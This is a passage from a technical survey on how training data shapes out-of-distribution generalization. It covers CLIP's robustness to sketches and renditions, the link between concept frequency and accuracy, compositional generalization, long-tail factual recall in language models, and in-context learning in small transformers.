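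For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses about 6. If CLIP and a typical ImageNet model both score 75 percent on ImageNet, the baseline on ImageNetV2 is 63 percent and CLIP scores 69, so CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to test five possible causes of CLIP's advantage: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of text in training, the wording of the class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

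To isolate the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on these images with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than the classifier. It scored 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on the sketches. Starting the training with the text part of OpenAI's already trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

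They then took away most of the text but kept varied images, using about 15 million Flickr pictures that do make CLIP more robust when it trains on them. They trained an image network first on the pictures alone and then on class labels, which they found by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. The network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet, close to the 37.9 percent of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the class descriptions also had no real effect, and models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

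Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions help indirectly by letting developers assemble a varied dataset without labeling it by hand. A varied dataset could help in two ways. Its many kinds of photographs might teach the model what a dog looks like in general, so that it recognizes a sketched dog without having seen sketches, or the dataset might already contain sketches of dogs.

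### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility in the nearness sense. Because OpenAI's training set is proprietary, they used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left about 200 million images. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. Pairs with high similarity tend to look alike in both content and style.

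By this measure, LAION was much closer to the sketches than ImageNet was. About 3.1 percent of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose with similarity. The model correctly identified 35 percent of sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69 percent of sketches with a duplicate in the training data.

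This shows that CLIP is right more often on closer inputs, but it doesn't establish that the close images cause the accuracy. A conventional drawing of a common object may be easy to recognize and also have many similar images on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close images from the training data and trained CLIP again from scratch.

For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. Suppose the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. A near-copy of the sketch at 0.95 and a drawing of a similar dog at 0.7 are both deleted, but a drawing of a cat at 0.5 stays. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the pruned set, so the closest training image to each test sketch was exactly as similar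 to it as the closest image in ImageNet.

The rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4 percent of the total. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 68.7 to 68.3 percent. A model trained on ImageNet with that accuracy on photographs would get only about 14 percent of the sketches right. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore about 36 points before the pruning and 31 after it, so the close images accounted for roughly 15 percent of the advantage. Pruning against six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images and still left accuracy on the sketches at 44.1 percent.

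Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images could not be the main explanation, and that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better. They also noted that the rule deletes drawings of dogs that resemble a test drawing of a dog, but leaves drawings of other animals and objects. They did not try to remove all sketches because they saw no clear way to decide whether some images, such as a photograph of a tattoo, belong to the category.

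### Removing the drawings altogether

A year later, several of the same researchers separated natural images from renditions by texture in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Images that keep fine texture count as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, count as renditions. Tattoos on a clearly visible arm go into a third, ambiguous class. One annotator labeled 19,000 LAION images this way, and the team used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest.

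They set the classifiers strictly, so that about 98 percent of the images accepted into a class belonged there. Nearly 64 percent of the collection ended up in neither clean set. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of equal size. The next table gives average accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch. For the last column, the researchers removed stray photographs and ambiguous images from the rendition tests.

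| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions roughly halved accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. A random selection differs from LAION-Natural by including ambiguous images as well as drawings, but replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions was enough to restore the missing accuracy. Cleaning the tests lowered accuracy most for the model trained on photographs, which suggests that some of its apparent success on drawings came from photographs in the drawing tests.

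Counts from the classifiers also explained the earlier result. At least 11 million of the nearly 16 million clear renditions in the 200-million-image collection remained in the set that the 2023 team had pruned against all six tests. The pruning had removed the drawings closest to the test drawings, but it left millions of others from which CLIP could learn how drawings depict things.

The table supports a weaker claim than that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". A model with almost no drawings in its training data reached 17.8 percent accuracy, which is far above chance because the tests have hundreds of classes. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Removing the drawings had little effect on robustness to unusual viewpoints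 or difficult photographs. On test sets of these, the model trained on LAION-Natural was about as robust as one trained on the full mixture.

The result also casts doubt on a strict use of the support sense. At least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images, consists of renditions. A process that produces ImageNet could therefore produce a drawing, so in the support sense, models trained on ImageNet are interpolating when they classify drawings. They still do it poorly, so the number of drawings in the training set evidently matters as well as their presence.

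### New pairings of class and style

Compositional generalization means handling a combination of parts that were each seen in training, but never together. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs and cats, but on sketches only of cats, might recognize a sketch of a dog. The 2023 paper ended with the question of whether this could account for CLIP's success. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built training sets to test this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

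The researchers combined captioned photographs with images from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They kept the training sets comparable in size and always tested on sketches of the same group of classes. At test time the model had to choose among all 345 classes, not just those in the test group. In the table, every training set includes photographs of all classes, and "other styles" means clip art, infographics, paintings and quickdraw doodles, also of all classes.

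| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of rival classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of rival classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The best result without training on any sketch of a tested class was 36.9 percent, which closes about 70 percent of the gap between training on photographs alone and training with direct examples. Adding sketches of unrelated classes to the photographs raised the result by 7.6 points, adding the other styles raised it by 10.6, and adding both raised it by 17.4, almost the sum of the two. Clip art and paintings of a dog evidently help a model recognize a sketched dog.

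Including sketches of rival classes in training slightly lowered accuracy, so partial coverage of a style can be worse than none. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of the rival classes, the model can learn to treat being a sketch as evidence for those classes, and it will then mislabel a sketch of anything else. To test this, they replaced the rival sketches with ImageNet sketches of things that are not DomainNet classes and so could not be answers in the test. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points without the other styles and by 8.8 points with them.

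CLIP failed much more clearly on doodles. When its training data included the other styles and doodles of only some classes, it correctly labeled 50.7 percent of new doodles from those classes and 1.7 percent of doodles from the remaining classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions naming the style had led the model to represent doodles separately from other images. Training with neutral captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on classes without doodles in training was only 0.7 percent.

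Kempf and colleagues next identified the units in the network that contribute most to recognizing a class in each style. Doodles shared fewer of these units with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. They infer that a new pairing of class and style works only if the model processes the styles in largely the same way. If it processes doodles with separate units, what it learned from photographs of dogs cannot help it recognize a doodle of one. The comparison is correlational and covers few styles, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

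Kempf and colleagues apply this idea to the 2023 experiment. The pruned LAION set still had photographs of dogs and drawings of other things, so CLIP may have combined the two to recognize drawings of dogs. They call this a possible key contributor to the result and say it needs further analysis. Some sketches of dogs could also have survived the pruning, which ensured only that no remaining image was closer to a test sketch than the nearest ImageNet image was. Kempf and colleagues' own experiments were smaller, with base datasets of about half a million to 10 million images.

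Their results also qualify the earlier finding about text. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP consistently did better. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the richness of CLIP's captions.

### Whether the sketches were covered

Whether CLIP interpolates when it labels a sketch of a dog depends on which training images count as covering that sketch. If only close matches count, CLIP extrapolates well, because it kept 89 percent of its accuracy on sketches after the 2023 team removed such images. If any drawings count, much of CLIP's success is interpolation, because it kept only 54 percent of its accuracy on renditions without them. If only sketches of dogs count, CLIP can extrapolate to the new pairing, and in the most favorable setup it reached 83 percent of the accuracy that direct examples give. These percentages are only roughly comparable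 because the test sets and models differ.

None of the three definitions fully predicts the results. Someone who judged coverage by the nearest image would have expected about 14 percent on the sketches after the pruning, which is off by 31 points. Someone who judged it by style would have predicted the drop in the 2024 experiment, but would also have wrongly expected CLIP to recognize doodles of unseen classes once it had seen other doodles. Someone who judged it by combination would have correctly considered those doodles risky, but could not have explained why unseen pairings work fairly well for sketches and almost never for doodles.

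More data helped only when it was of the right kind. With anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training images, the model trained on photographs stayed at about 40 percent of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random selection of images, on most of the cleaned rendition tests. Adding renditions to the training data closed the gap. Marcus's network similarly needed odd numbers rather than more even ones. But it could not apply what it learned about one digit to another, whereas training on sketches of some objects helped CLIP recognize sketches of unrelated ones. CLIP behaved much like Marcus's network only on the doodles.

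### Combinations in newer models

Later work tries to explain when new combinations succeed. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations in training separately. Variety produced compositional generalization, and sheer quantity did not. With more combinations in training, models came to represent an image as a sum of parts, one for each concept. In the case of class and style, this would mean

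embedding of an image = class part + style part

and therefore

sketch of a dog = photo of a dog + sketch of a cat − photo of a cat

If this held exactly, a model would need only 350 of the 2,070 pairs that DomainNet's 345 classes and six styles make. Photographs of every class, plus one class in each of the other five styles, would determine all the parts. Uselis and colleagues prove that such a structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. The models they tested, from the CLIP and DINO families, scored above chance on new combinations but well short of perfect, which suggests that these models have the structure only partly.

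The formula's weights are 1, 1 and −1. Because one weight is negative, a new combination such as the dog sketch can lie outside the convex hull of the other three images while staying in their flat space, which is extrapolation in Ord's sense.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) adds that the parts should be close to perpendicular. CLIP's score for "cat" depends on the dot product of the text and image embeddings, which is the sum of a contribution from the class part of the image embedding and one from the style part. The style part contributes nothing if it is perpendicular to the text embeddings of the classes, but if the sketch direction points partly toward "cat", every sketch gets a higher score for "cat". Kempf and colleagues suspected this kind of error with rival classes. The paper finds strong evidence of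 nearly perpendicular parts across the CLIP models and the newer SigLIP family, and reports that this structure correlates with accuracy on unseen combinations.

Image generators also depend on the variety of combinations in their training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained generators on a fraction of the possible combinations of properties such as color and shape, with each value of each property appearing at least once. The generators' ability to produce the missing combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in training than on the number of images.

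Training on a narrow dataset after pretraining can also hurt generalization. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after additional training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, still fail on some unusual combinations. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, describes a model mislabeling or overlooking a skateboard shaped like a cake. The paper attributes this to the object differing from what the training images and texts associate with the word "skateboard". But an object that looks strange to people may still be in a web-scale training set, as the sketches were in CLIP's, so that explanation has to be checked against the training data.

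## Accuracy and how often a concept appears in training

Some large image collections are public, so researchers can count how often a concept, such as a skateboard, appears in them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in five such collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models (ten CLIP models and 24 image generators). The concepts came from 27 test sets and included objects such as goldfish, scenes such as an abbey, and activities such as brushing teeth. They wanted to know how often the training data had contained the tested concepts, because the term "zero-shot" can suggest that these concepts are new to the model.

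### Counting concepts

They searched captions and images separately. For the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an index from each word to the captions containing it. A concept with several words matched any caption containing all of them. For the images, they used RAM++, an automatic tagging model that estimates the probability that a concept is present, and accepted a tag only if that probability was above 0.7. A training example counted toward a concept if both its caption and its image matched.

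This double condition excludes many examples. The caption and image shared no concept in 5 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the collection, and a manual check of 200 pairs per collection gave similar figures. The counts are therefore low estimates, and a concept with a count of zero may still have been present.

### A fixed gain for each tenfold increase

Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its count grew by the same factor:

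accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching training examples, a is the accuracy with one example, and b is the number of percentage points gained when n grows tenfold. For illustration, if a and b were both 10, a concept with 100 examples would have an accuracy of 30 percent, one with 1,000 examples 40 percent, and one with 10,000 examples 50 percent. Going from 30 to 40 percent would require 900 more examples, and going from 40 to 50 percent would require 9,000 more. Reaching 80 percent would require 10 million examples in total. The paper's title refers to "exponential data" because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with accuracy.

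The next table gives the measured averages for four CLIP models that use the same type of image network (ViT-B-16) but were trained on different collections. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of images.

| Training set | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
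| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

If the zero column is left out, accuracy rises by between 4 and 14 points with each tenfold increase in how often a concept appears, so the straight line is only an approximation. The line also describes averages over groups of concepts, which hide the differences within each group. On two of the smaller collections, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the dip comes from words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and from broad words such as "dog" that cover many different-looking things.

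For the image generators, automatic scores followed the same pattern, but human ratings from an existing benchmark did not follow it consistently. The researchers therefore ran their own small study, in which six participants compared Stable Diffusion's headshots of 360 named people with real photographs. Likenesses were better for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions.

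As with the drawings in ImageNet, being inside the support of the training data is not enough for high accuracy. A concept is inside the support if it appears even once, but accuracy keeps rising as the number of examples grows from a handful to thousands.

### Two controls

A concept with more training images is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images. To separate the effect of frequency from that of similarity, Udandarao and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on a set of 200 million images after removing the 50 million most similar to ImageNet test images, using the pruning method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The control is incomplete because the pruning targeted ImageNet, while the evaluation covered 17 classification datasets.

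The other control used 30 million synthetic images with synthetic captions, whose creators had chosen a different mix of concepts from the web's. The relation held there too, and for CLIP variants with modified training objectives, so it does not seem to depend on one dataset or one training objective.

### Concepts with a count of zero

The main plots leave out concepts with a count of zero because the search may have missed them. When Udandarao and colleagues included these concepts, they made up 60 to 70 percent of the lowest-frequency group, and the overall trend remained. The paper describes accuracy on them as significantly lower than on other concepts. That is true for the three smaller collections, but on LAION-400M accuracy was about the same as for concepts with one to ten examples, and slightly higher with two other image networks.

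Missed images are one possible explanation. Another is that a model can work out some concepts from others it has learned. For example, the name "red-necked grebe" describes the bird to anyone who knows what a grebe is.

Comparing the table's rows gives some support to the second explanation. Accuracy was 51.8 percent on concepts with a count of zero in LAION-400M, but 39.2 percent on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 examples in CC-3M. The groups contain different concepts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. How well a model recognizes a concept evidently depends on the rest of its training data as well as on the examples of that concept.

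### The long tail

Over two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the collections. This distribution has a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that each occur rarely but together make up a sizeable share.

To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!*, a set of 130,000 new images of 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and eggnog. Half of these concepts had fewer than 100 matches in LAION-400M. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet. They describe the difference as up to 20 percentage points, but their full results include larger ones. For example, OpenAI's best model in the comparison scored 75.5 percent on ImageNet and 45.3 percent on the rare concepts. The best model overall scored 83.4 and 71.9 percent.

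Rarity may not explain the whole difference. Many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft types that closely resemble others, and they would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

### Why more data helps slowly

Web collections contain concepts in similar proportions, even when their makers gather and filter them differently. The correlation between concept counts in any two of the four collections in the table was between 0.63 and 0.97. A crawl ten times as large will therefore contain about ten times as many goldfish and ten times as many wormsnakes. Accuracy rises by the same number of points for both, so the gap between them remains. To go from 10 examples of a concept to 10,000, a collection of 400 million images would have to grow to 400 billion.

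The results on the rare concepts agree with this arithmetic. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale. With the larger network ViT-L-14, a tenfold increase in count raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points on LAION-400M, so the formula predicts a gain of roughly 3 to 6 points. The measured gain on *Let It Wag!* was 4.4 points, from 46.6 to 51.0 percent. Choosing the data differently helped more than adding data, as the same network reached 63.0 percent after training on DataComp, a smaller collection with stricter filtering.

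A related question is how often a model will meet something entirely absent from its data. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers it without any knowledge of what is missing:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of items seen)

This is because an item removed at random from a sample is of a kind missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind. The chance of this is the share of such items in the sample. The next item to arrive is compared with a sample just one item larger, so its chance of being of a new kind is nearly the same.

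In an illustrative long-tailed distribution, user requests fall into ten groups, each making up 10 percent of all requests. The first group contains 10 kinds of request, the second 100, and so on up to 10 billion, and all kinds within a group are equally common. A sample of one million requests would include about 100,000 from each group. Each kind in the first few groups would appear many times, while almost every request from the last few groups would be the only one of its kind.

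| Requests in the sample | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next request is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 526,000 | 53% |
| 10 million | 4.3 million | 43% |
| 100 million | 33 million | 33% |
| 1 billion | 226 million | 23% |

Each tenfold increase in data covers about one more group and lowers the chance of a new kind of request by 10 percentage points. Coverage grows much faster without a long tail. If requests were spread evenly over 100,000 kinds, only about 45 kinds would appear exactly once in a sample of one million, and the chance of a new kind would be below 0.01 percent.

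The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. It also treats a kind as covered after one example, although CLIP's accuracy was still rising after a thousand examples. Finally, it depends on what counts as a kind, which matters most when people ask about combinations.

### Pairs of concepts

The 4,029 concepts form about 8.1 million pairs (4,029 × 4,028 / 2) and nearly 11 billion triples. No dataset covers these evenly. Uselis and colleagues examined which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and found that most possible combinations are missing. Plausible ones such as "melted apple" occur rarely or never.

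Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether CLIP does worse when a familiar object appears in unfamiliar company. Rare pairs often consist of rare words, so they used a measure that corrects for this, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log( p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) )

If each of two words occurs in 1 percent of captions, chance alone would put them together in 0.01 percent. A pair that occurs together ten times as often has a positive PMI, and one that occurs together a tenth as often has a negative PMI, although the individual words are equally common in both cases.

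Qu and Xie paired ImageNet objects with other concepts to make 200,000 pairs. They used a language model to write a caption for each pair and an image generator to turn each caption into an image, then tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy closely followed the pair's PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 points lower for the 5 percent of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5 percent with the highest. Using much larger CLIP models narrowed the difference only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

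An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, where the difference was 10 points. Additional training on such edited photographs reduced it to 1 point on new edited photographs but hardly changed the result on the generated images.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They selected real photographs whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. CLIP matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as it matched photographs of familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the number of times each object appeared in training. For two objects, this is the square root of the product, so counts of 100 and 10,000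 give the same prediction as two counts of 1,000. The researchers infer that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them, but that the rarest object limits the result.

The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues count a photograph of five objects as a new combination even if every pair among the five occurred in training. They also accept an answer if the right match is among the model's top ten, whereas Qu and Xie require the top label to be correct, and a second object can easily change which label ranks first. Even in the harder test, CLIP kept about 70 percent of its accuracy on the least expected pairs, so it recognizes objects partly independently of what usually appears with them.

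Experiments by Uselis and colleagues on scale and diversity help explain why a larger crawl may not improve this. They trained image networks to name two properties, such as color and shape, with three values each and only a few of the nine combinations in the training set. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations did help. Networks trained on less than 10 percent of the possible combinations were at chance on the rest. Those trained on 25 to 75 percent reached 60 to 80 percent accuracy, and only those trained on more than 75 percent passed 90 percent on most datasets.

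For two properties with 100 values each, the 75 percent requirement means covering 7,500 of the 10,000 combinations. If embeddings were exact sums of parts, as in the formula for class and style, 200 combinations (two per value) would be enough. Among the pretrained models, CLIP came closest to this additive structure on color, and the image model DINOv2 came closest on shape.

### Facts and tasks in language models

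Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar dependence on frequency in text. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The language model BLOOM answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points per tenfold increase.

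Questions about rare facts could be harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, once on all documents and once after removing those relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, which is good evidence that training on those documents improves accuracy. They expected a fivefold increase in data to help little, since different text collections cover the same facts in similar proportions. They also projected that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

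Frequency also affects tasks with a fixed procedure. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models, because they learn by predicting text, would be sensitive to the probability of the correct answer even where probability is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step. In one task, o1 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy ranged from 47 percent when the decoded message was an improbable string of words to 92 percent when it was a probable one.

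How common the task was mattered less. o1 was 99.9 percent accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, and 100 percent accurate with first letters. It used far more reasoning on the rare version, though, and differences in accuracy returned when the researchers made the problems harder.

Newer measurements separate what a model has stored from what it can retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction (for example, from Oasis to the club where the band first played, and from the club to the band). The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are below, with the two recall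 rates given as shares of the stored facts. "Thinking" means that the model reasons before it answers.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The recall test is stricter than the storage test, so some drop from the first row to the second is expected. But each test is equally strict for popular and rare facts, and the gap between the two kinds of fact grows from 5 points for storage to 21 for recall. Thinking reduces the gap to 12.5 points. Popularity here means Wikipedia page views, which are only a proxy for frequency in the training data.

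Within the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model failed to store from 85 to 23 percent, but failures to recall stored facts became more common. Scaling up thus removed many failures and turned some storage failures into recall failures.

Thinking does not always help with rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on facts for which sources support more than one answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol used thinking, the share of questions for which it gave every supported answer rose by 14 percentage points. In some cases, though, a model that had listed all the answers without thinking gave only one when it used thinking.

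*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary programming languages and in five deliberately strange ones. The best models, among them GPT-5.4, solved all 80 in Python but at most 11 percent in any of the strange languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Public code in the strange languages is between 340 and 60,000 times scarcer than code in Python, but these languages are also hard by design. Scarcity does not explain the ranking among the strange languages, since models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 public repositories, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028.

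### Whether frequency effects rule out general rules

Even an ideal reasoner would have to learn from examples what an ocarina looks like, or that Dante came from Florence, because no rule implies either fact. The correlations between accuracy and frequency therefore don't establish that models store examples and have no general rules. The slow rise in accuracy does show that models learn names and facts inefficiently, but that is a separate weakness.

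When a task has a rule, a model can learn it and still be more accurate on common answers. Suppose a model decodes a message with occasional slips, and the evidence from its decoding favors the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If the correct word is 100 times rarer than the other in ordinary text, a model that combines both kinds of evidence will favor the wrong word by 5 to 1. If the correct word is 100 times more common, the model will favor it by 2,000 to 1, even though the rule is the same. McCoy and colleagues likewise suggest that o1's way of generating text may favor probable strings. Memorization alone can't easily explain o1's 47 percent accuracy on improbable messages, since those messages are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

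People show frequency effects too. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the frequency of a text affects how fast people read it. This effect is no reason to think that readers don't know the rules of grammar.

This reply shows only that frequency effects are compatible with general rules. Evidence for the rules has to come from cases where familiar parts appear in new combinations, and CLIP's results in those cases are mixed. If a model recognized objects entirely independently of one another, pasting an unexpected object into a photograph would reduce its accuracy no more than pasting an expected one.

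Controlled training can separate the two influences better than web data can. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed an artificial task into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies and trained models of several sizes. The larger models learned the task at frequencies too low for the smaller ones. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the model's size, and a count from the training data alone cannot show which tasks a model is unable to learn.

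## Small language models trained on data with known limits

Nobody can list everything that a web-scale model was trained on, so any claim that a task was new to it is open to doubt. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* points out that a language model in use almost never receives exactly the text it was trained on, but how far a prompt lies from that text is usually unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data. They write the program that generates the data, so they know exactly which tasks it contains and can test the model on tasks just beyond them. The experiments below use transformers, the type of network behind LLMs.

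### Learning a function from examples in the prompt

An LLM can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, as with the modified additions that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a version with numbers in place of words. The prompt has the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

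and the model has to predict f(xₙ₊₁). Each training prompt uses a newly drawn function f. In the simplest case, every x is a list of 20 numbers, and f multiplies them by 20 hidden coefficients and adds up the results. The list of coefficients is the task. Twenty examples determine the coefficients exactly, and least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, finds them. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training had not included these coefficients, so it could not have memorized the answers.

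Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on two families of functions at once. In one experiment, half the training prompts used linear functions with 20 nonzero coefficients and half used linear functions with only two. Given 16 examples of a new function, which is too few to determine 20 coefficients, the model was about as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone. It evidently identified the family from the examples. Models trained on only one family did poorly on the other.

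The model's predictions for functions with three to seven nonzero coefficients fell between those of the two specialized models, which suggested it might be able to blend families of functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this possibility with straight lines and cosine waves of a single variable. A model trained on both predicted well when the examples came from a line or a wave. When they came from a weighted average of the two, such as half a line plus half a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one component dominated.

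They also tested waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in 10 million fell below 0.01 or above 5. The model did well on moderately rare frequencies and failed on the extreme ones.

Each weighted average lies between a line and a wave that the training program could have produced, so it counts as interpolation in the hull sense. The hull sense therefore predicts that the model would succeed, but it failed. The support sense correctly predicts this failure, because the program never produced a sum of a line and a wave. But it doesn't predict the failure on extreme frequencies, which the program could produce but very rarely did. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pretraining data than on an inductive bias toward general solutions.

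### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a transformer trained on a limited set of tasks can learn a solution that works far beyond them, provided the set is large enough. They used linear functions with eight coefficients and random noise in the outputs. They drew a fixed number of these tasks before training and reused them throughout, rather than drawing a new function for every prompt.

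They compared the transformer with two ideal methods. The first assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It gives each training task i a weight that depends on how well the task fits the examples:

weight of task i ∝ exp( −(sum of squared errors of task i) / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The method scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the training tasks as its estimate. No method does better on the training tasks. The second method, ridge regression, assumes only that the coefficients follow a bell curve around zero. For a single coefficient w, its estimate is

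w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²)

Suppose there were only two training tasks, y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt contained ten examples of a new task, y = 5x, all with x = 1 and y = 5. The squared errors add up to 160 for the first training task and 40 for the second. Their weights are proportional to e⁻³²⁰ and e⁻⁸⁰, so the second task gets practically all the weight, and the first method estimates w as 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 50/10.25, or 4.88, and more examples would bring its estimate closer to 5.

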